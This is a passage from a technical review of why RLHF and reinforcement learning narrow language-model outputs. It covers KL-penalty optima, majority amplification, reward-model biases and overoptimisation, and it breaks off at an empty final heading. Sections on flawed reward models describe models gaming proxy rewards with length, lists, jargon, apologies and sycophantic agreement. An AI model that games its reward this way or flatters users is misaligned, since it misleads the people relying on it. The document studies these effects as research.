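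With an entropy bonus alone, the odds of one reply over another still grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards divided by the weight of the bonus.

When two replies have equal rewards, the exponential equals 1, so the optimal model keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are normal in training on verifiable rewards, where every correct answer usually earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. If the reference model is fifteen times as likely to solve a problem by one correct method as by another, so is the optimal model. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second way in which the objective specifies narrow output, because a rare correct answer does not become more likely relative to a common one.

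This supports their thesis less strongly than the result on small gaps does. When correct answers have equal rewards, the objective removes wrong answers and leaves the balance among the correct ones unchanged. Any imbalance comes from the reference model, and the objective does not correct it.

If the better reply is also the rarer one, which of the two is more likely after training depends on β. In one of the team's simulations, the rewards were 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model gave the higher-reward option about a seventh of the probability of the other. According to the formula, the two are equally likely when β is about 0.13. The simulated model favoured the more common option at 0.15 and the higher-reward one at 0.10. The higher-reward option gets nearly all the probability when β is much lower, while raising β well above 0.13 only brings the common option's lead close to the roughly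 sevenfold lead it had in the reference model.

### Reversing the direction of the penalty

KL divergence is not symmetric. The standard penalty, the reverse KL, averages over replies from the model in training. A forward KL penalty averages over replies from the reference model instead:

KL(ref, π) = Σ ref(y) × log(ref(y) / π(y))

This becomes very large if the model almost never gives a reply that the reference model often gives, so researchers commonly expect it to protect variety. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this penalty as well:

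opt(y) = β × ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. For the four-reply example at β = 0.1, the formula gives probabilities of 0.76, 0.20, 0.036 and 0.010. The effective number of replies is 2.0, up from 1.7, but the added variety comes from the two worst replies. The second reply, which is nearly as good as the first, gets slightly less probability than under the standard penalty.

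Reversing the penalty makes the collapse less severe when β is very small. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives an upper limit on the total probability of all options other than the best: β × (1 − the best option's reference probability) / (the smallest reward gap). For the four replies at β = 0.001, the limit is 0.6%. The second reply would keep a probability of about 0.3%, so a user might see it once in several hundred samples. Under the standard penalty, its probability would be below 10^−43. Equally rewarded replies keep their reference ratio under both penalties.

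*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still blames reverse KL. Its argument concerns the divergence between the model and the reward-shaped target, not the penalty for leaving the reference model. Standard reinforcement learning minimises this divergence in the reverse direction, which has a reputation for settling on one peak of the target and missing the rest. The paper proposes approximating the forward direction instead.

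GX-Chen and colleagues trace that reputation to models that are too simple to represent the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model reaches the same target in either direction if training runs to the end, though the direction may still matter if training stops early. When the target has nearly all its probability on one reply, a model that matches it perfectly will be just as narrow.

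### From a slight majority to near-total dominance

When people disagree, the objective can lead a model to ignore the minority preference, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Suppose someone asks a model to suggest a drink, and 51% of people prefer the answer "coffee" while 49% prefer "tea". A perfect reward model scores coffee slightly higher, so without a KL penalty, the optimal model recommends coffee every time.

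With a penalty, the outcome again depends on β. If a share p of people prefer coffee, a reward model that fits their comparisons perfectly has a reward gap of log(p / (1 − p)). If the reference model is neutral between the two drinks, the optimum raises the human odds to the power 1/β:

odds of coffee = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

| Share of people who prefer coffee | Model's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
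| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

The popular example in which a 51% majority preference displaces all others therefore requires a very weak penalty or none. At β = 0.1, that majority grows only to 60%, but a 70% majority becomes almost total, as Xiao and colleagues also report. All of this assumes that the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues add that matching human proportions is a sensible goal only for questions with no single correct answer.

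Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a similar result for both RLHF and DPO: when groups of people disagree, both methods can amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. They trace this to the KL penalty doing two jobs at once, which shows when the penalty is split in two:

−KL(π, ref) = entropy of π + Σ π(y) × log ref(y)

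The first part favours varied replies, and the second favours replies that are likely under the reference model. A single β sets the weight of both, so a developer who lowers it to let the model move further from the reference model also weakens the only term that favours variety.

Xiao and colleagues describe another way collapse can happen, through a lopsided reference model. At β = 1, the optimum reproduces human proportions only if the reference model is neutral. If the reference model gives 99% of its probability to one of two replies, the result stays lopsided unless the reward strongly favors the other reply. When they sampled pairs of replies from reference models based on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and OPT (1.3 billion), one reply very often had nearly all the probability. They suspect that length is responsible, since the probability of a whole reply shrinks with every extra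 token.

That measurement compares two exact strings, but a model can recommend either coffee or tea in thousands of wordings. A large probability ratio between one coffee reply and one tea reply is therefore weak evidence of how often the model recommends each drink.

Their own RLHF runs also stayed far from the extreme. With the Llama model, entropy was 1.05 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 0.1, and the trained models stayed very close to the reference model at both settings.

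### How a small lead grows during training

The formula for the optimum describes where training should end up, but another experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the path training takes also matters. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either number equally as long as the format was right. The optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. But across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only 1s or only 2s. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The rest settled on 2, which the formula cannot explain because the optimum still favours 1.

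Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mechanism. They reduce the problem to a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. The model holds a score for each outcome, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts the scores in tiny steps that raise the average reward. For any two outcomes i and j,

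rate of change of log(p(i) / p(j)) = p(i) × a(i) − p(j) × a(j)

where a is the advantage, here an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Each advantage has the outcome's own probability in front of it because the model samples common outcomes more often, so they receive more updates.

If three replies, A, B and C, have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying each advantage by the reply's probability gives 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B. The log-odds of A over B therefore start to rise at a rate of 0.04, although the two replies are equally good.

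In this example the rate simplifies to p(C) × (p(A) − p(B)), so it depends on the presence of the bad reply. If all three replies had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and nothing would move. As C disappears, the drift slows down. Solving the equation gives these values:

| Probability of C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Ratio of A to B | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
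| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 3.8 | 0.0057 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.0008 |
| 0.0001 | 0.965 | 0.035 | 28 | 0.00009 |

The ratio more than doubles by the time C has fallen to 1%, so variety is lost even though the objective rewards A and B equally. Progress then slows. Reaching the third row takes about nine times as much training as reaching the second, and the fourth takes about nine times as much again.

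#### Two claims that go too far

Probability ratios diverge much more slowly than the exponential rate Sinha and colleagues claim. They assume that an outcome's advantage can stay constant while its probability grows, but the advantage shrinks to zero as the average reward rises towards the outcome's own reward. In the example with A, B and C, the ratio eventually grows roughly as the square root of training time. With just one good and one bad reply, it grows roughly in proportion to time. The equation still leads to complete collapse in the end, but a real run may stop long before then.

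Sinha and colleagues' proof covers only plain expected reward, though they also state that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, provided that the objective remains expected reward. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, because each reply's reward in effect becomes r − β × log(p / ref). Once A has gained on B relative to the reference model, A's effective reward is lower than B's, which pulls the ratio back. If the starting probabilities are also the reference probabilities, the optimum at β = 0.1 is 0.625 for A, 0.375 for B and about 0.00001 for C, so A and B keep their original ratio of 5 to 3. Later in the paper, Sinha and colleagues describe the penalty as a force that opposes collapse and needs careful tuning, which fits the mathematics better.

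A penalised run can still overshoot the optimum. The model starts out identical to the reference model, so the penalty has no effect at first and A gains on B just as it would without one. When β is small, the correction is weak, and the run may end before A's lead has shrunk to its optimal size. This could explain some of the collapsed runs in the 1-or-2 task. Random variation between small batches could also explain some of them, and would help explain why some runs settled on 2.

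Small-scale experiments by Sinha and colleagues support the mechanism. On a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. The researchers trained a model using GRPO with an entropy bonus. GRPO is a relative of PPO that scores each attempt against others in its group and needs no value model. The model found both destinations early in training, but by the end nearly every attempt went to the one with more paths.

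They also trained Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on puzzles with many valid solutions, this time with a KL penalty. After GRPO, its samples covered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid block structures and 9.5% of the valid logical formulas. Coverage was much higher with their own method, IPS-GRPO, which shows that the model could cover more of the solutions. But they give no figures for Gemma before training, so it is unclear how much variety GRPO removed.

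### Whether a KL penalty rules out collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a formal objection to the whole argument. It proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the optimum under a KL penalty does too, and concludes that the model cannot collapse to a single option or a small set of them.

The proof is sound, since the formula multiplies one positive number by another. The conclusion about small sets does not follow, because a positive probability can still be negligible. At β = 0.1, the fourth reply in the example has about a 1 in 110,000 chance of being sampled. At β = 0.01, its chance is about 10^−44, and even the second reply appears about once in 30,000 samples. Someone who draws sixteen replies could not tell this model from one that had collapsed completely.

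Korbak and colleagues and GX-Chen and colleagues therefore agree on the formula. They disagree about whether β is large enough in practice, compared with the reward gaps, to preserve variety, which is an empirical question. In one test on ordinary chat prompts, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and sampled ten replies to each test prompt. Embedding-based diversity fell from 0.220 to 0.193 with GRPO and to 0.192 with RLOO, a similar algorithm. The number of distinctly different replies went from 4.0 to 3.96 with GRPO and 3.9 with RLOO, which is within the margin of error, and n-gram diversity rose. Diversity changed far less than the optimum for a small β would suggest, probably in part because training lasted only three passes over about 10,000 conversations.

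In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on tasks with several correct solutions, using six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. On a task called PantryPlan, the strongest penalty preserved variety, with a diversity score of 0.93 compared with 0.91 before training, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 83% of problems. On a mathematical task, MathIR, the same β left diversity at only 0.10, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 21% of problems. An alternative method that rehearsed correct solutions from earlier in training raised that figure to 82% on MathIR, with a diversity score of 0.04.

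## The case that flawed reward models cause the narrowing

A reward model learns to approximate human judgement from a limited number of comparisons, and it scores some features of a reply too highly, such as length or bullet points. Reinforcement learning then makes those features more common because they are an easy way to raise the score. On this view, replies to very different questions become similar in length, layout and tone as a result.

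Suppose the four replies in the earlier example are equally good, but the reward model scores the first one 0.3 too high. With correct rewards, the optimal model would keep the reference probabilities and an effective number of 3.6 replies. At β = 0.1, the error multiplies the first reply's odds by exp(3), or about 20. That reply's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.93, and the effective number falls to 1.4.

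Random errors can reduce the variety of replies to a single prompt in this way, but they favour different features on different prompts. The reward model makes replies to different prompts alike only if it overrates the same features on every prompt.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic comparisons of chat replies (RLCD). Replies grew longer in all three, with the average on WebGPT rising from 100 tokens to 230.

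To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the team sorted replies into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. They averaged these gains, weighted by the number of replies in each bin, and divided that average by the total gain. The result is the share of the gain that remains when comparing replies of similar length.

| Preference data | Standard PPO | PPO with a stronger KL penalty |
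| --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 2% | 15% |
| RLCD | 27% | 19% |
| Stack | 53% | 57% |

Length therefore explains 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT under standard PPO. That figure is unreliable because the replies before and after training differed so much in length that few bins contained both. The stronger penalty kept the lengths closer together, so the 85% measured with it is probably a better estimate. On Stack, replies were already near the length limit before PPO, so adding words could raise the reward less.

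The team also dropped the reward model and rewarded replies only for being close to a target length. A panel of OpenAI models, standing in for human judges, preferred the resulting WebGPT model to the SFT model 56% of the time, against 58% for standard PPO. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may have favoured long replies, but that can't fully explain these results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT replies gave longer text than the length-only reward but won only 48% of comparisons.

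Penalising long outputs worked badly. When the researchers subtracted a length penalty from the reward, the reward did not rise during training on WebGPT or Stack. Training succeeded only on RLCD, where replies averaged 72 tokens, compared with 94 under standard PPO and 59 before training. The judges preferred the penalised model's replies to standard PPO's only 44% of the time.

Changing the preference data sometimes worked better. On Stack, the researchers balanced the comparisons so that longer replies won no more often than shorter ones. PPO then produced replies of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203, and the judges preferred them to standard PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing left most of the reward model's length bias in place, and on WebGPT it reduced the reward model's accuracy almost to chance. The Stack result is good evidence that the tendency to lengthen replies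 came from the reward and isn't built into PPO.

A slight preference for longer replies in the data was enough to create a strong bias toward length. In WebGPT, people preferred the longer reply in 55.7% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among replies to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons, and that their most confident predictions, including wrong ones, favored the longer reply.

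The shortcut can also appear when a reward model scores unfamiliar text. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a reward model on replies from other language models and tested it on replies from their own. The reward model chose correctly 72% of the time when the better summary was longer, but 34% of the time, well below chance, when it was shorter. In seven of ten task types, its accuracy was below chance on pairs where the shorter reply was better. PPO creates a similar mismatch, since the model in training drifts away from the replies used to train the reward model.

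Length bias looks weaker in newer reward models, and in some of them it has reversed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. It checked whether each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, both when the correct answer was concise and when it was padded to more than twice the length. An older model favoured padding. Several recent ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, penalised padding so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a padded correct one. On general chat prompts, the absolute correlation between reward and length averaged only 0.10 across the five models. A bias towards short replies could still narrow the range of lengths, but the very strong effects of 2023 are a poor guide to current systems.

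None of these experiments measured variety directly. The length results show how a reward flaw produces one shared trait, but replies of the same length can say quite different things, so the results don't show how much diversity of meaning is lost.

### Formatting and flattery

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest causal evidence on layout. The researchers built a preference dataset of about 71,600 pairs, from which they had removed replies with the target formatting. A reward model trained on it preferred a reply with a list to the same reply without one only 51% of the time. When they added roughly 500 pairs in which the reply with a list always won, that figure rose to 77.5%. Adding the same number of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

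Zhang, Xiong and colleagues next trained dialogue models using reward models with different amounts of planted bias. The bias carried over into the replies, which contained more lists and bold text than the starting model's. PPO and an online version of DPO, which collects new replies during training, amplified the formatting more than ordinary DPO did on a fixed set of pairs. They argue that adding formatting is easier than improving content. Because they planted the bias themselves, it almost certainly caused the extra formatting.

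Outside such experiments, it is harder to tell whether a preference for lists is an error. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared reward models' choices with people's. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon, but on only about 15% of those that tested lists, because people liked the lists too.

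When only one of two replies in the reward models' training data had list-style structure, annotators chose that reply 65.5% of the time. Suppose a reward model learned exactly that preference, the reference model was equally likely to use a list or not, and the replies differed in no other way. The formula for amplified majorities in the previous section shows that the optimal model at β = 0.1 would use lists 99.8% of the time. Nearly all replies can therefore end up with the same layout even when the reward model is accurate, because the objective magnifies a small preference. Reward error is a better explanation for jargon and vagueness, where the reward models departed from human choices.

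Reward models favour flattery some of the time. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could judge correctly unaided and added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The five reward models then scored the wrong answer higher between 24% and 63% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses prompts that contain a misconception and compares 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. It reports that public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on a significant portion of the prompts. Written principles do not reliably prevent this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model learned from the judgements of an AI following a constitution (a written list of principles) that discourages sycophancy, but still gave sycophancy positive weight.

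Sycophancy should make replies to the same prompt express more similar opinions. Its effect across prompts is less obvious, because users with opposite views would get opposite answers, though perhaps in a similarly admiring tone.

A case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, so the dialogue model kept apologising until training collapsed. Other reward models give higher scores to confident wording, which can affect the dialogue model's calibration as well as its tone.

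### A preference for familiar text

Lists and apologies can make text more or less predictable to an outside model, depending on how common they were before training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a bias that would lower both the outside model's perplexity and the diversity of replies. They argue that people comparing replies tend to prefer familiar, easily processed text even when it is no more useful, and call this typicality bias. They cite evidence from psychology such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have encountered often.

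They measure familiarity by the probability that the base model gives a reply, so the learned reward becomes

r(y) = u(y) + α × log ref(y)

where u is the reply's true usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The base model also serves as the reference model here. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty gives

opt(y) ∝ ref(y) × exp(u(y)/β) × exp(α × log ref(y) / β)

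where ∝ means "proportional to". The last factor equals ref(y)^(α/β), so

opt(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

Among equally useful replies, the factor containing u is the same for all, which leaves only the reference probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. This has the same effect as a sampling temperature of

T = β / (α + β)

applied to whole replies. With α at zero, T is 1 and the optimal model keeps the reference proportions. Any positive α lowers the temperature. Typicality bias therefore fills a gap in the argument from the objective, which predicts no narrowing at the optimum among replies with equal rewards.

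If the four replies in the running example are equally useful, the formula gives these results, with the reference model as the outside scorer:

| α/β | Equivalent temperature | Effective number of replies | Outside perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 5.7 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The two columns on the right must fall together. As the exponent γ = 1 + α/β increases, the logarithm of outside perplexity changes at a rate of −Var(log ref), where Var is the variance over the model's own replies, and the logarithm of the effective number of replies changes at a rate of −γ × Var(log ref). A variance cannot be negative, so both keep falling until the remaining replies are all equally likely under the reference model. A researcher who used outside perplexity to measure fluency would see an improvement at each step.

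#### How large the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The replies in each pair had the same correctness rating, and the researchers tested whether the more probable one tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one large base model and 0.65 with another. If one reply's average log-probability per token was a standard deviation higher than the other's, its chance of being rated more helpful rose from 50% to about 59%.

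With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the formula gives a temperature of 0.15, which would be a drastic loss of variety. But the estimate and the formula use different quantities. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole reply. If the reward contains the average, the exponent for replies of N tokens is

1 + α / (β × N)

For 100-token replies at β = 0.1, this is 1.06, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.95. At β = 0.001, it is 6.7, which again gives a temperature of 0.15. The measured bias would therefore have a small effect when the penalty is moderately strong and a large effect when it is very weak.

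The estimate may also include things other than a preference for familiar text. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may be more probable. Longer replies also tend to have a higher average log-probability, because later tokens are usually easier to predict, so a preference for length alone would produce a positive α. In four other preference datasets, the more probable reply was preferred 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but those pairs were not matched for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets.

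Zhang, Yu and colleagues stress that typicality bias would remain even with a perfect reward model, because the bias is in the human choices that the model learns to predict. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point and adds that collecting more preference data would not remove the bias. Typicality bias is a flaw in the reward only if the reward is meant to measure usefulness to the reader rather than to predict annotators' choices.

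### Overoptimisation

If the reward model is only roughly right, training against it should help at first and do harm later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used the gold model to label pairs of replies, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then optimised a dialogue model against a proxy. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

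They describe the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning,

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

and for best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score,

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

The fitted constant a reflects the early gain, and b reflects how quickly errors in the proxy overtake it. According to these formulas, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning and at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on samples of up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

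Larger proxy models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies barely did better than chance. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data can take a model. The achievable gain grows roughly as

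√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes log M, further movement brings no more true improvement. The logarithm makes data an expensive remedy, since ten times as many comparisons extend the useful divergence by only about 2.3. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion.

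The same rise and fall appears with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using a language model as a judge to check each reply against a list of criteria. A stronger judge, not used in training, scored replies to a separate set of questions. The scores it gave peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's scores kept rising to 72%. Many criteria, such as being well organised, recurred across prompts. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy that criterion on every prompt, whatever the answer contains.

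Optimizing a flawed reward doesn't always improve quality at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) presents a small exact model with two faulty rewards. One overrates rare, poor outputs, and true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 before it falls. The other overrates an output that is already common, and true quality declines from the start. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers deliberately rewarded a legal model for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

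These curves show that a model can exploit its reward, but Gao and colleagues plotted quality against KL divergence, and neither measures variety. A model can reach a high KL divergence from its starting point by replacing one wide range of replies with another.

### How to separate reward error from the objective

The main objection to this explanation is the previous section's argument that the training objective can narrow output even when every reward is correct. Reward error could therefore add to the narrowing without being its main cause. With better reward models, a dialogue model would stop apologising to everyone, but it might still give every user the same excellent answer.

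The design that Gao and colleagues used could separate the two causes. Researchers would train two copies of the same SFT model, one on the gold reward and one on a proxy, with the same prompts, algorithm and β. They would first put the two rewards on the same scale, so that β has the same strength in both runs. At several points in training, they would draw perhaps sixteen replies to each held-out prompt and compare the variety of replies within and across prompts at equal KL divergence.

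The gold reward is correct by definition, so reward error could not cause any narrowing in the gold run. Any further loss of variety in the proxy run would come from errors in the proxy reward. If flawed rewards are the main cause, the gold run should keep most of its variety while the proxy run settles into shared layouts and phrases. The two runs should narrow by similar amounts if the objective is the main cause.

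Yang, Guo and colleagues come closest to this comparison. In some runs, they randomly dropped 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, which made any one shortcut less dependable. Those runs kept their diversity late in training, while the ordinary run collapsed into low-entropy, template-like replies. On the medical questions, reward on the training task was nearly the same, at 98.0% with all the criteria and 97.6% with half of them dropped. The templates were therefore hardly necessary for a high score, which supports the view that the flawed reward caused the narrowing. But dropping criteria also adds noise to the updates, which might preserve variety by itself, and both versions relied on the same imperfect judge.

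A gold reward model would not settle whether typicality bias causes narrowing, because it was trained on human choices and may itself have the bias. To test for this effect, researchers could add a known multiple of the base model's average log-probability to the gold reward in a third run. Setting the multiple to 0.57, the measured size of the bias, would show how much narrowing the bias adds at a realistic β and reply length.

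## Which stage of training removes the variety

The reward objective and flawed reward models can explain only the variety lost during preference or reward training. If most of it is already lost by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a better reward or a stronger KL penalty will recover little. Researchers disagree about how much variety remains after SFT, and the best-known early example of narrow output came from a model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF.

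### The text-davinci-002 episode

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous researcher Janus (2022) compared OpenAI's davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that the question has no single answer, in almost the same words, even at a temperature of 1. Many of the reply's tokens had probabilities above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Rewording the request often changed the preferred number, but text-davinci-002 usually still gave that number a probability of 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% under an even spread.

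Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text turned into nonsense, although each reply followed the usual template until the first nonsensical token. Janus also changed words partway through a reply and let the model continue. The model usually worked the change in and then returned to the same closing sentence, sometimes word for word. But some prompts did not produce this sameness. When the prompt imitated a Python session printing a random number, text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly than davinci did.

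Janus, like many others at the time, blamed RLHF for the loss of variety, but OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Janus corrected the essay and took RLHF out of its title, but pointed to similar behaviour in models that had been trained with RLHF. One of these, an OpenAI summariser optimised too hard against its reward model, wrote its summaries to a single template and repeated the same misspellings.

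Even with the correction, reinforcement learning may still be partly responsible for the loss of variety. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, their outputs may already have been less varied, and supervised fine-tuning could have copied that.

#### The comparison with text-davinci-003

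OpenAI's next model, text-davinci-003, was trained with PPO against a reward model. Like text-davinci-002, it was built on the base model code-davinci-002. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) compares all three models. It found that text-davinci-003 did not settle on 97, and that across four random-number prompts, the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than that of either trained model. The older davinci also reproduced another of Janus's examples, a story whose narrator kept walking out. Somebody left in six of ten attempts at low temperature.

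This evidence is thin because two of the four prompts imitated a Python session and a command line, and Janus had already found that text-davinci-002 gave varied numbers in a Python session. The post also suggests that the KL penalty kept text-davinci-003 close to the base model. But the penalty normally measures distance from the SFT model, so it cannot bring back variety that SFT has already removed. A commenter suggested instead that OpenAI had mixed some of the original training text into the reinforcement learning stage.

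The same commenter objected that the test measured the wrong thing. In the commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 wrote poems that were all alike, while text-davinci-002 could easily switch topics and forms. If a model can word each sentence in many ways, its next-token entropy would look normal even if it ended every story at a wedding party, as one early RLHF model did. The post's author replied that the results were not meant to refute mode collapse. The author had also tried comparing whole completions with sentence embeddings, but gave up when similar texts had embeddings that were far apart.

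The objection is consistent with the controlled experiments by O'Mahony and colleagues in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, where SFT and reward-based training affected token-level and whole-output diversity differently. The stage that lowers token entropy the most may not be the stage that makes whole replies the most alike.

### PPO compared with supervised fine-tuning

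The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning removes variety comes from the summarisation experiments of Kirk and colleagues. Besides the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they trained five sizes of OPT, an older family of open models from Meta, with SFT and then PPO. These are the scores for the smallest and largest OPT models, averaged over three ways of dividing the Reddit posts into training and test sets. Higher scores mean more variety.

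| Model and measure | Within prompt, SFT | Within prompt, RLHF | Across prompts, SFT | Across prompts, RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125M, corrected n-grams | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 125M, embedding distance | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 125M, NLI | 0.26 | −1.08 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 6.7B, corrected n-grams | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 6.7B, embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
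| 6.7B, NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen identical summaries would have an n-gram score of about 0.06, so the largest RLHF model was writing almost the same summary of a post each time. But its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's. In the smallest model, RLHF reduced diversity both among summaries of the same post and across different posts. Unlike in LLaMA, the within-prompt NLI scores also fell sharply in the OPT models, so their summaries of a post became more consistent in content as well as wording.

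Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the reward model alone makes summaries of different posts alike, by using it to pick the best of 16 samples from the SFT model. With LLaMA, the chosen summaries were at least as varied across prompts as ordinary SFT samples on the n-gram and embedding measures, while the PPO model's were slightly less varied. The loss therefore came from training against the reward model rather than using it to choose among samples, although PPO can also move much further from the SFT model than best-of-16 sampling can.

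Another of their results conflicts with the theory. According to the formula for the optimum, a stronger KL penalty should generally preserve more of the reference model's variety. But when the team trained LLaMA with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, stronger penalties produced less variety within prompts and generally worse summaries. The paper does not explain why. The runs may have stopped far from the optimum, in which case the formula does not reliably predict what PPO does.

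In the experiments, PPO removed much of the variety that remained after SFT. The team did not measure the base models' diversity, so the results do not show how much SFT had already removed.

#### Performance on unfamiliar inputs

RLHF improved the summaries even though it reduced their variety. Kirk and colleagues tested the summarisers on Reddit posts and news articles, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each summary was better than a reference. The RLHF model beat the SFT model on both, and best-of-16 sampling beat RLHF. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so RLHF did not make the model less sensitive to the change of material.

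The team found a clearer advantage for RLHF in general instruction following, using models from AlpacaFarm, an open research project. The models were trained mostly on simple instructions. On a moderately different set of instructions, the win rates of RLHF and SFT against reference answers fell by about the same amount, though RLHF's win rate directly against SFT rose by about 3.5 percentage points. On instructions with several linked steps, such as sorting a list of emotions into two categories and then explaining the choice, RLHF's performance fell much less than SFT's.

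GPT-4's judgments are a weak point in the news result. In a check on 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time, while human judges preferred each model's summary 30% of the time. The sample is too small to overturn the main finding, but its human judgments don't support RLHF's lead on news. In the check on Reddit posts, human judges favoured RLHF by 48% to 40%, while GPT-4 scored both models at 40%.

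### Olmo 3, stage by stage

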